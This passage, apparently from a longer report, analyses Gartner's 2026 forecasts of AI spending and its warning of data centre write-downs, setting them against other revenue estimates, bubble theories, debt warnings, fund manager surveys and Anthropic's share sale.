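Gartner publishes a separate forecast of worldwide AI spending, which it raised throughout 2026. Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion for the year in January and $2.59 trillion in May. Gibson's *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (2026) reported $2.7 trillion in September. The November forecast was $2.746 trillion, according to IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), and $4.05 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Amounts in the table are in trillions of dollars.

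| Forecast published | All AI spending, 2026 | All AI spending, 2027 | AI infrastructure, 2027 | Everything else, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2.52 | 3.34 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| May 2026 | 2.59 | 3.49 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| July to September 2026 | 2.67 | About 3.63 | 1.98 | About 1.65 |
| November 2026 | 2.75 | 4.05 | 2.40 | 1.65 |

Between January and November, Gartner raised its 2027 forecast for infrastructure spending by 37% and for everything else by only 4%, and some of the 4% came from adding AI agents for consumers to the forecast. Data centre owners pay for much of the infrastructure and have to recover the money from what customers spend on software and services. Gartner added about one dollar to its forecast for that spending for every ten it added for infrastructure.

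Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn’t Adoption. It’s AI Spend* (2026), an August article for managers, projects AI spending of $5.6 trillion "by 2030", which is also a yearly amount. Gartner's July forecast for clients already put 2030 spending at $5.95 trillion, so the article probably used an older edition of the forecast. Infrastructure makes up $2.79 trillion of the $5.95 trillion, and almost a third of that is phones, computers and other devices that run AI, which data centre owners don't have to pay for.

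Gartner's estimate of what data centre owners will receive can be checked against the July forecast, in which AI spending other than infrastructure totals about $11.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. If the owners received 30% of that, they would get about $3.5 trillion, close to Gartner's maximum of $3.6 trillion.

The match is worse for 2030 alone. The July forecast implies $3.16 trillion of such spending that year, while Hong reported revenue of $4.4 trillion. Hong's figure includes consumer products, and if these include consumer AI devices, the comparable July total is $3.8 trillion. Without the devices, a 30% share would give owners about $0.9 trillion in 2030 instead of $1.3 trillion. On the illustrative spending path that fits Gartner's totals, owners would at best break even after depreciation.

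### Signs that the warning used an older spending forecast

Gartner's September forecast of $2.16 trillion for servers, storage and network equipment in 2030 is higher than the nearly $2 trillion of AI capital spending in the October research note. The note's figure covers only AI, but it should include buildings and power equipment, which the September figure leaves out. Ordinary servers could account for the difference. Or Sommer, McDonald and Lovelock may have used the previous quarter's forecast of $1.36 trillion, which would leave more of their total for buildings.

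The October spending path looks low compared with Gartner's November forecast, in which spending on AI-optimised servers rises from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027. In July, Gartner had not expected this spending to reach a similar level, $981.7 billion, until 2030.

If servers make up 60% of AI capital spending, $957 billion of servers implies about $1.6 trillion of capital spending in 2027. Even with no growth afterwards, the total for 2027 to 2030 would be $6.4 trillion, above the $6 trillion in the warning. If servers make up 75%, spending would be about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and would need to grow by only 11% a year to reach $6 trillion. Some companies outside Gartner's group of AI providers also buy AI servers, so the providers' spending is probably a little lower than these estimates. But nothing in the November release, which links to the October warning, indicates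 that Gartner expected providers to respond to it by spending less.

### Why high spending and poor returns can go together

Gartner's spending forecasts can be consistent with its write-down warning because they measure how much is spent, regardless of whether buyers recover the money. According to Gartner, the forecasts rely heavily on the sales of more than a thousand technology vendors. A server therefore counts in full once a manufacturer has sold it, even if the buyer never earns the money back.

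Lovelock publicly presents Gartner's spending forecasts and helped write the research note behind the warning. In July, CFO Dive quoted his remark that AI infrastructure growth "remains rapid despite concerns about an AI bubble". He was describing sales, and could do so while thinking the concerns are justified.

Higher spending can lower the return if it buys the same machines at higher prices. Memory prices more than doubled in a year, and Lovelock told Gibson's readers in September that demand for AI infrastructure was "inelastic", meaning that buyers hardly cut back when prices rise. Microsoft's managers attributed about $25 billion of the company's planned 2026 spending to higher component prices. Suppose a neocloud's servers bring in $24 million a year after running costs and last six years. If they cost $100 million, the yearly profit before tax is about $7.3 million. If they cost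 $120 million, the profit falls to $4 million.

Gartner also had doubts about customers before October. In July Gartner (2026) reported that companies' AI budgets were "coming under greater scrutiny" and forecast only $64 billion of spending on AI models and platforms in 2026. In August it reported that 84% of finance chiefs struggled to measure the return on AI. A finance chief who can't measure the return will find it hard to defend a much larger budget, even if the return exists.

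One passage in the September databook is harder to reconcile with the warning. Gartner observes there that buyers increasingly see servers as "revenue-generating assets" that can earn money from AI "over many years". Three weeks later it called the same assets "rapidly depreciating". The statements don't contradict each other, because the first describes what buyers believe and the second describes what Gartner expects to happen to the servers. But a client who read only the databook could have taken it as encouragement to buy.

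### How far forecasters revised their figures

Gartner and other forecasters raised their projections. The next table compares earlier and later versions of each projection. It includes two from September 2025, when Gartner (2025) first published a forecast of AI spending for 2026, and one from October 2025, when Gartner (2025) forecast spending on data centre systems.

| Projection | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
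|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oro, all data centre capex in 2030 | $1.7 trillion (February 2026) | More than $3 trillion (August 2026) | More than 76% |
| Gartner, AI-optimised servers in 2026 | $330 billion (September 2025) | $528 billion (November 2026) | 60% |
| Gartner, data centre systems in 2030 | $1.36 trillion (June 2026) | $2.16 trillion (September 2026) | 58% |
| Wall Street analysts' consensus, hyperscalers' capex in 2026 | $527 billion (December 2025) | About $800 billion (August 2026) | 52% |
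| Gartner, data centre systems in 2026 | $582 billion (October 2025) | $879 billion (September 2026) | 51% |
| IDC, AI servers and storage in 2029 | $758 billion (October 2025) | $1.08 trillion (July 2026) | 42% |
| Citi, AI-related capex in 2026–2030 | $8.0 trillion (before March 2026) | $8.9 trillion (March 2026) | 11% |
| Gartner, generative AI models in 2026 | $26 billion (September 2025) | $28 billion (November 2026) | 9% |

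The figure for AI models hardly moved while the forecasts for machines rose by about half. Owners may be building far ahead of customer demand, or Gartner may be underestimating what customers pay, as OpenAI's revenue suggests. If Gartner has also underestimated the rest of AI revenue, the $3.6 trillion will turn out too low.

Forecasters have also underestimated actual spending. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by about 20%, but Goldman found that it grew by more than 50% in both years. The five largest American hyperscalers spent about $413 billion in 2025. The December consensus for 2026 implied growth of 28%, but by August analysts expected about 94%. In October 2025, Gartner forecast that spending on data centre systems would grow by 19% in 2026, and a year later it expected growth of more than 70%.

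This record of low forecasts comes entirely from years of rapid growth, so it doesn't show that the spending forecasts for 2030 are also too low, or that forecasters would notice a turning point in time. Software Strategies Blog points out that the forecasts have risen along with the hyperscalers' guidance, so the figures for 2029 and 2030 would probably fall most if that guidance levelled off. The agreement among the forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, since several firms base their figures on the plans of the same five companies.

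If companies again spend more than expected and revenue doesn't keep up, owners will have more than $3.5 trillion at risk. The tendency to underestimate spending therefore doesn't make Gartner's warning too pessimistic.

### Other estimates of the revenue needed

IDC and Dell'Oro forecast what companies will spend but don't estimate the revenue that would justify it. Bain and Goldman estimate that revenue, though they use different tests.

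| Estimate | Revenue needed | Revenue in sight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, total through 2030 | $8.5 trillion | At most $3.6 trillion | At least $4.9 trillion |
| Bain, each year by 2031 | $6 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion | At least $4.2 trillion |
| Goldman, each year, for 2026 spending | $0.3 trillion | $0.07 trillion | $0.23 trillion |

Gartner's shortfall of $4.9 trillion accumulates over several years, while Bain's similar figure of $4.2 trillion recurs every year. Bain also counts all revenue from AI services, while Gartner counts only the part that reaches data centre owners.

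Measured by the year, Gartner's spending forecast leads to much the same revenue requirement as Bain's. On the illustrative spending path with six-year depreciation, data centre owners would need about $1.9 trillion in 2030 to cover their costs and earn 12%. If they receive 30% of AI revenue, customers would have to spend about $6.5 trillion that year, close to Bain's $6 trillion for 2031.

Bain's estimate has also risen sharply from a year earlier, when it put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030, with a shortfall of $0.8 trillion. The requirement has since tripled, and the shortfall has grown more than fivefold because the revenue Bain expects rose by much less. Bain's "revenue in sight" is what existing AI applications could bring in, so the shortfall estimate depends on nobody inventing a valuable new one by 2031. Bain's chairman for technology, David Crawford, said only that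 companies were building "well ahead of the demand curve".

Goldman's note of 25 September used the least demanding test, whether revenue would cover costs without any profit. Goldman calculated that the five largest American hyperscalers need roughly $300 billion in yearly revenue to cover depreciation and running costs on about $800 billion of spending in 2026, or 37.5 cents a year for every dollar spent. It estimated that AI had raised cloud revenue by only about $70 billion a year above its earlier trend. Comparing the two figures is a little unfair to the companies, since much of what they bought in 2026 had barely started to produce revenue, and Meta's return comes through advertising, not cloud sales.

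Goldman's ratio, applied to all the equipment in use in 2030 on the illustrative path, gives a break-even revenue of $2.1 trillion a year if the equipment lasts four years and $2.4 trillion if it lasts six. Both figures are well above $1.3 trillion, the most revenue that Gartner's forecast implies for owners. The ratio may not apply exactly to AI equipment, because it comes from the companies' total capital spending, which includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. It still suggests that Gartner's conclusion would hold under a more conventional calculation than its own.

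Citi is more optimistic than Gartner, even though its numbers look even worse for the owners. In March it expected $3.3 trillion of AI revenue from 2026 through 2030 against $8.9 trillion of capital spending, or 37 cents of revenue per dollar spent, compared with at most 48 cents in Gartner's figures. But Citi also found that hyperscalers earn yearly cash returns of roughly 30% on their infrastructure investments, which appears to be two and a half times Gartner's hurdle rate of 12%.

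A cash return is usually measured before depreciation, whereas ROIC is measured after it. If equipment lasts six years, depreciation takes about 17 percentage points of the 30%, leaving 13% of the purchase price before tax and about 10.5% after tax. If it lasts four years, only 5% is left before tax. Citi's figure also includes older cloud equipment, which was profitable long before the AI boom, so the AI equipment could be earning much less.

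## Whether the spending is a bubble

Data centre owners who earn less than Gartner's 12% will disappoint their shareholders, but that alone wouldn't make AI a bubble. In 2026 people used "bubble" to mean share prices above what future profits justify, more capacity than customers will pay for, or borrowing that companies can't repay. All three occurred in telecoms around 2000, but each can occur without the others, so evidence of one may be weak evidence of the others.

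### Prices, capacity and debt

The economist Markus Brunnermeier, in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008), defines a bubble by price. An asset's fundamental value is the present value of the cash it will pay its owners. In a bubble the price is higher than that, because buyers expect to resell the asset for even more:

*price = fundamental value + bubble*

The bubble part pays no dividends, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow as fast as the return they demand. Suppose a share costs $100, its future profits are worth $80, and investors want 12% a year. They must expect the extra $20 to become $22.40 within a year. If they also see a 10% chance that it will vanish by then, they must expect it to reach about $24.90 if it survives. A price bubble therefore has to keep growing, and it has to grow faster when investors think it is more likely to collapse.

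Eugene Fama doubted that the word "bubble" is useful, because nobody can observe fundamental value. In *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2014) he defined a bubble as an irrational rise that implies a predictable fall, and he found no reliable evidence that anyone can predict such falls. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) on American industries whose shares had more than doubled within two years. In 21 of 40 cases the shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years. Later returns were not unusually low on average, though, because many of the other industries kept rising. A steep rise therefore makes a crash much more likely, but an investor who sells after every such rise gains little.

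Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) looked at why people buy. Rising prices attract attention, stories spread to explain them, and the stories bring in buyers who push prices up further. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) focused on credit. A new technology or market raises profits, lenders finance more and more buyers, and borrowers come to need new loans to pay old debts. The crash starts when lenders hold back, and Elon Musk said in October 2026 that they were holding back from neoclouds.

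| Case | Prices above what profits justify | More capacity than customers pay for | Debt the borrower can't repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameStop, a shrinking American shop chain whose shares rose about twentyfold in January 2021 | Yes | No | No |
| A hyperscaler that builds an unwanted data centre out of its profits | No | Yes | No |
| A neocloud with full data centres whose loan falls due while nobody is lending | No | No | Yes |
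| Iridium, a satellite phone company that went bankrupt in 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some people would call the hyperscaler's case a bubble, and others a bad investment. Its shareholders lose money, but no lender does, and if investors expected the waste, the share price already reflects it.

A useful technology can ruin the people who pay for it first. Iridium spent about $5 billion on its satellites, went bankrupt within a year of opening its service, and sold its assets for about $25 million. The satellites worked, and the new owners built a lasting business on them. AI's usefulness therefore does not guarantee that the first owners of its data centres will get their money back.

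### What Gartner's warning bears on

Gartner's warning is about capacity. It compares what owners are building with what customers will pay, and it concerns debt mainly through the prediction about neoclouds. Gartner gave no view on share prices in the release. If investors already expect large write-downs, share prices may reflect them, in which case someone who buys today won't lose more when companies record the write-downs.

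The word "bubble" doesn't appear in the release as Gibson reprinted it. Will Sommer, the analyst behind the warning, had used it a year earlier, when Gartner predicted a shake-out among sellers of agentic AI. He said that correction was "distinct from speculative bubbles fueled by systemic financial engineering, fraud or policy". Gartner compared it with earlier corrections in energy, telecommunications and the dot-coms. Most economists would call at least the telecommunications and dot-com episodes bubbles, so Gartner and the people who warned of a bubble differed partly in vocabulary.

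Sommer also said in 2025 that a speculative bubble could still form if investment became "detached from agentic AI's intrinsic potential to deliver tangible and commensurate economic value". By October 2026 he expected data centre owners to receive less than half the revenue they needed, which sounds close to his definition of a bubble. But the revenue forecast stops in 2030, and the technology could deliver its value later. He could consistently believe that owners are spending too much too early on something that will eventually be worth it.

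Gartner came closest to giving a view on prices in May 2026, when another of its analysts, John Lovelock, referred to "AI hype and valuations that reflect aspirations to transform the broader economy" in a release that forecast 47% growth in AI spending for the year. He contrasted those valuations with the small, cautious projects that companies were actually buying.

### The case on each side

The strongest case for a bubble in 2026 combined all three senses of the word. Gartner, Bain and Goldman Sachs calculated that AI revenue was far below what the construction required. Investors had nevertheless paid prices for shares that assumed high profits, as Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, had complained since July 2025. Chipmakers and cloud companies supported demand by investing in their own customers. The builders had also begun to borrow heavily, which worried the Bank of England.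 If customers spent less than expected, shares, loans and suppliers' stakes in their customers would lose value at the same time.

People who argued that the spending was not a bubble pointed first to a shortage of computing capacity, which Microsoft and Amazon said they could not build fast enough to relieve. They also argued that the largest builders were very profitable, unlike many telecoms companies of the 1990s. Jerome Powell made this point in October 2025 as chair of the US Federal Reserve. In the same month Goldman's strategists, led by Peter Oppenheimer, argued in *Why We Are Not in a Bubble… Yet* that share prices had risen largely because profits had. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expected that a crash would hurt shareholders more than the financial system, because companies had not financed the boom with debt.

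Both sides could draw arguments from Goldman because its revenue calculation concerned capacity, while its strategists were writing about share prices. The premise about revenue is harder to check than those about share prices, suppliers' investments and debt, because it depends on what customers will pay by 2030.

### Whether share prices are too high

Goldman's strategists found that the seven largest American technology companies traded at about 27 times the annual profits analysts expected two years ahead, compared with about 52 times for the leading technology companies of 2000. Slok used a similar ratio but concluded that the ten largest American companies were more overvalued than in the 1990s. The results differ partly because the ten largest companies of 2000 included Exxon and Walmart, which were much cheaper relative to profits than Cisco. Goldman's comparison is fairer for technology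 shares. Both comparisons date from the year before Gartner's warning.

The low ratio is reassuring only to someone who already believes the AI spending will last. It divides the price by expected profits, which is a bigger weakness in this boom than in most because one company's AI spending is another's profit. Nvidia earns its money from the hyperscalers' capital spending, and the hyperscalers have so far charged only a small part of that spending against their own profits as depreciation. If the spending stopped and expected profits halved, investors who thought they were paying 27 times profits would have paid 54 times, slightly more than in 2000.

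Prices also moved a great deal in the autumn. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) put the loss in market value of the companies in the Nasdaq composite at more than $4 trillion in a single week of November, part of which they then recovered. Such swings suit Shiller's account, in which stories drive prices. Fama's followers have an answer, because a small change in expected growth can justify a large change in price. In the simplest valuation formula,

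*price = next year's payment to shareholders ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

a share on which investors want 10% is worth 50% more if they expect its payments to grow by 8% a year for ever instead of 7%. Nobody knows AI's long-term growth to within one percentage point, so wild prices are compatible with sensible investors.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Two months later Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Critics call this circular financing, because the money a supplier invests can return to it as sales.

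A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. A chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab. The lab spends the money on computing from a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a gross profit of $7 billion and owns a stake it values at $10 billion, but it has paid out $13 billion and received $10 billion. The stake is a good investment if the lab later finds enough customers, but if the lab fails, the stake is worthless and the chipmaker has lost $3 billion by in effect giving its chips away.

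Telecoms suppliers did something similar in the 1990s. By September 2000, Lucent, a large American telecoms equipment maker, had committed about $8.1 billion, nearly a quarter of its yearly sales, to financing its customers. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt, Lucent lost the sales and the loans.

The best reply is that circular money covers only part of the demand. Even if Anthropic spent all $15 billion on its contract with Microsoft, it would still need the other $15 billion from elsewhere. The $2 billion that Nvidia paid for CoreWeave shares in January 2026 is about 5% of CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for the year. Most chip purchases by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta involve no investment by the supplier. Buying shares in a customer also differs from lending to one, as Lucent did, because a supplier that owns shares gains if the customer succeeds and can't push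 it into bankruptcy by demanding repayment.

This reply is convincing against the claim that AI demand is fake, but weaker against the worry that the companies would fail together. If a lab collapsed, its suppliers would lose both sales and the value of their stakes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, raised concerns about this kind of connection, describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

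### Borrowing and the official warnings

Gourinchas's premise that the boom didn't depend on debt became much less accurate within a year. According to Dow Jones, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with strong credit ratings, and equal to about two-fifths of the $735 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend in 2026, though the Bank may count other companies as hyperscalers.

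The hyperscalers could easily pay the interest on their bonds. At 6%, $305 billion of bonds costs about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the cash that Amazon's operations alone generated in the twelve months to September. If a bubble means debt that borrowers can't pay, the hyperscalers were far from one in 2026. The danger lay with neoclouds such as CoreWeave, where interest already took nearly a quarter of revenue, and with AI labs that had promised to buy more computing than their sales could yet pay for.

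Some of the risk is hard to see because hyperscalers don't always borrow in their own name. A hyperscaler may have a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrow the money for a data centre. The hyperscaler then rents the building and guarantees part of the loan. It doesn't report the loan as its own but may have to pay if the venture fails. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion.

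That figure is easy to confuse with Gartner's, which also exceeds $4 trillion. The Bank counted what hyperscalers have promised to pay, including rent and purchases over many years, while Gartner counted the value of assets that all AI providers might have to write down through 2032. A hyperscaler could make all its promised payments and still write down the equipment, so neither figure confirms the other.

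The Bank of England also began warning about AI before Gartner did. In July 2026 it added AI to its existing worries about high share prices, public debt and risky lending to companies, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). On 1 October the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that the boom could bring market shocks. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported that the Bank put AI debt issued so far that year at about $450 billion, a figure that covers more than hyperscalers' bonds.

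Bailey returned to the subject on 9 November. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the risks he saw: markets might overvalue the returns, profits might arrive late, or the public might lose trust in AI. Gartner is also concerned about late profits, since it doesn't expect the 12% return before the end of 2032. But Bailey added that AI investment was helping the British economy, and the Bank said in its November report that it was supporting growth worldwide. The Bank also found that the autumn's market swings had spread little and that the British financial system had coped well.

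Other institutions worried mainly about asset prices. The European Central Bank raised the possibility of an "AI-related asset price bubble" in November 2024. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. Central banks have to prepare for unlikely events, so their warnings are evidence that a crash would do harm but only weak evidence that one is coming.

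### Railways and 1990s telecoms

The historian Andrew Odlyzko estimates that British railway investment peaked at about 7% of GDP in 1847. Peck puts the AI buildout at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, which he found was larger than the averages for earlier booms. The British peak was nearly twice that average, so the AI boom is unusually large but not the largest on record. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, although passengers used the lines for generations.

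British railway companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament authorised at the height of the boom. This is an encouraging precedent for data centre owners, because most of the spending in Gartner's warning was still only planned. If investors withdraw their money early enough, much of the overbuilding never happens. But many railway investors had bought partly paid shares and had to keep contributing after prices fell. Owners of AI data centres have signed long contracts that could similarly oblige them to keep paying.

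The telecoms boom is a closer match, because companies misjudged both how fast demand would grow and how much traffic their equipment could carry. In the late 1990s industry leaders said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was roughly doubling every year. Even that extraordinary growth left the builders ruined. At the same time, new equipment let each glass fibre carry many times more traffic. By 2002 companies were using less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre they had laid in the United States.

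People who reject the comparison point out that AI chips are busy, whereas most of the fibre lay unused. This is the most important difference between the two booms, and it is strong evidence against a glut in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because more efficient software could have turned the shortage into a surplus by then.

A surplus of AI chips would also be harder to wait out. Fibre that went unused for ten years could still carry video afterwards, usually for an owner who had bought it cheaply, but a chip with a six-year life loses half of that life if it sits idle for three years. Owners of AI chips therefore depend more on demand arriving on time than railway or telecoms companies did.

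### What fund managers believed

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month, and its November 2026 survey was the best evidence of what they thought after Gartner's warning. John (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, that the survey covered 169 investors managing $461 billion. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. The investors answered between 6 and 12 November, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026).

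The managers also named the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, and 34% chose an AI bubble. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) points out that such answers are opinions and do not establish that a bubble exists. A manager can name a bubble as the worst danger while thinking it improbable. In November 2025, Bank of America asked more directly whether AI shares were in a bubble, and 53% said they were, according to Fi-Desk's *Investor Demand*.

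| Survey | Sample | AI bubble is the top tail risk | Companies invest too much | Net overweight in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | — | 45% | Net 20% | — |
| February 2026 | 190 managers, $512 billion | — | Nearly a third | — |
| October 2026 | — | 23% | — | 37% |
| November 2026 | 169 managers, $461 billion | 34% | 38% | 12% |

"Net 20%" means that the share of managers who saw too much investment exceeded the share who saw too little by 20 percentage points. Fi-Desk calls this a majority, but 35% against 15% would give the same result. If the later figures aren't net, they can't be compared exactly with the first. The last column is also a difference. Eastmoney explains that it is the share of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark minus the share who hold less, so the fall from 37% to 12% doesn't measure technology's share of their portfolios.

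Fund managers believed that companies were investing too much before Gartner issued its warning. Fortune (2025) reported that they held this view in November 2025 for the first time in two decades, and *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (Cingari, 2026) reported that it reached a record high in February. The managers were still optimistic about markets in both February and June. *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter, 2026) described them in June as "steadfastly bullish", despite some concern about a possible bubble.

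The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the top risk rose by 11 percentage points, to 34%, between the October and November surveys, the period in which Gartner published. With samples of about 170, a change that large is probably not due to chance. But each manager can name only one top risk. According to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), an uncontrolled rise in bond yields was the most common answer in September and October, at 31% to 33%, then fell to 13% in November. Managers who stopped naming bond yields had to name something else, and some probably chose AI without becoming more worried about it. The November share for AI was also lower than the 45% of a year earlier.

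John attributed the sell-off in technology shares to worries that spending on data centres might slow after the American elections. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, reports that only 16% of managers wanted companies to raise capital expenditure, the lowest share since May 2020. When asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% named the bonds of AI hyperscalers and 30% named private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Bank of America's strategists, led by Michael Hartnett, described the message as "pause AI capex".

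The same managers held only 3.6% of their assets in cash, only 3% predicted a recession, and more of them were overweight in technology than underweight. Low cash and large holdings don't show that managers disbelieved their own answers about overinvestment, because a manager who expects a bubble to grow for another year can make money by staying in and may lose clients by leaving early. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), found that hedge funds bought heavily into technology shares during the dot-com boom and sold many of them before they collapsed.

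### Anthropic's share sale

On 19 November, five weeks after Gartner's warning, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the sale came to about $81 billion and that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors who seriously doubted AI as a whole would not have paid that price.

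Anthropic's first-day gain of 17% is not a sign of mania. First-day gains on American share offerings have averaged a little under 20% since 1980, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, and averaged about 65% in 1999 and 2000. Very large offerings usually gain less than average, so Anthropic's buyers were enthusiastic, but much less so than buyers in the dot-com years.

Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune, in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were trading at roughly $120, about 45% above that price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company's market value had therefore risen by almost $0.7 trillion in less than two weeks. Morningstar, a research firm, had valued the shares at $92 on 23 November, so its analysts would have called them cheap at the offer price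 and expensive in December.

A small number of buyers set these prices, so the prices can be badly wrong in either direction. Anthropic's valuation implies about 18 billion shares, of which it sold little more than 5% in the main offering. When so few shares trade, optimists can buy all of them, and pessimists have trouble borrowing any to bet against the company. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler described an extreme case in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its maker of handheld computers. Investors then paid so much for Palm shares that 3Com's remaining stake in Palm was worth more than the whole of 3Com.

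A correct price for Anthropic would not prove Gartner wrong. Anthropic earns its money from AI models and rents much of its computing, and Gartner expects most AI revenue to go to companies that own little infrastructure. If owners build too many data centres, rents will fall, and so will Anthropic's costs, except where it has already fixed the price. An investor who believed all the figures in Gartner's release could therefore sensibly have sold CoreWeave and bought Anthropic.

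The sale makes one part of Gartner's warning less urgent. If Anthropic received all $81 billion, it could pay the $44.9 billion it owes Microsoft for computing through 2033 almost twice over. Data centre owners would then collect more revenue for a few years, whether or not Anthropic's customers spend enough. But this money comes from shareholders, so it can postpone a revenue gap without closing it.

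### Who used Gartner's warning

Reporters used the warning to support different conclusions. Hong used it to argue that the supply of AI revenue isn't "endless" and that spending had outrun it, a claim about capacity close to Gartner's own. Kobie set the warning beside concerns that data centre and cloud companies might be overvalued, although Gartner had said nothing about their share prices. Osmonbekov quoted the prediction about neoclouds as evidence for a credit crisis in an article about Musk and the debt markets. Louda added a poll that asked readers whether AI was a new bubble for investors, without defining "bubble".

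The most influential people in the argument seem to have formed their views without Gartner. John's report on the November survey and the Dow Jones report on the Bank of England's warning don't mention the firm. The Bank had published its concerns in July, and fund managers had complained of overinvestment for a year. No investor, strategist or central banker seems to have said publicly that the $3.5 trillion figure changed their mind. It may have influenced some privately, but people who already expected poor returns would have found little to disagree with, and those who expected AI revenue to keep multiplying had no reason to accept Gartner's revenue forecast.

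The clearest change of tone was at Gartner. In October 2025 Sommer told product managers to see consolidation as "a regular part of the product life cycle" and not to conclude that an economic crisis was inevitable. A year later he still expected consolidation, but Gartner now also expected write-downs if owners failed to earn a sustainable return, and estimated that these might put $3.5 trillion at risk.
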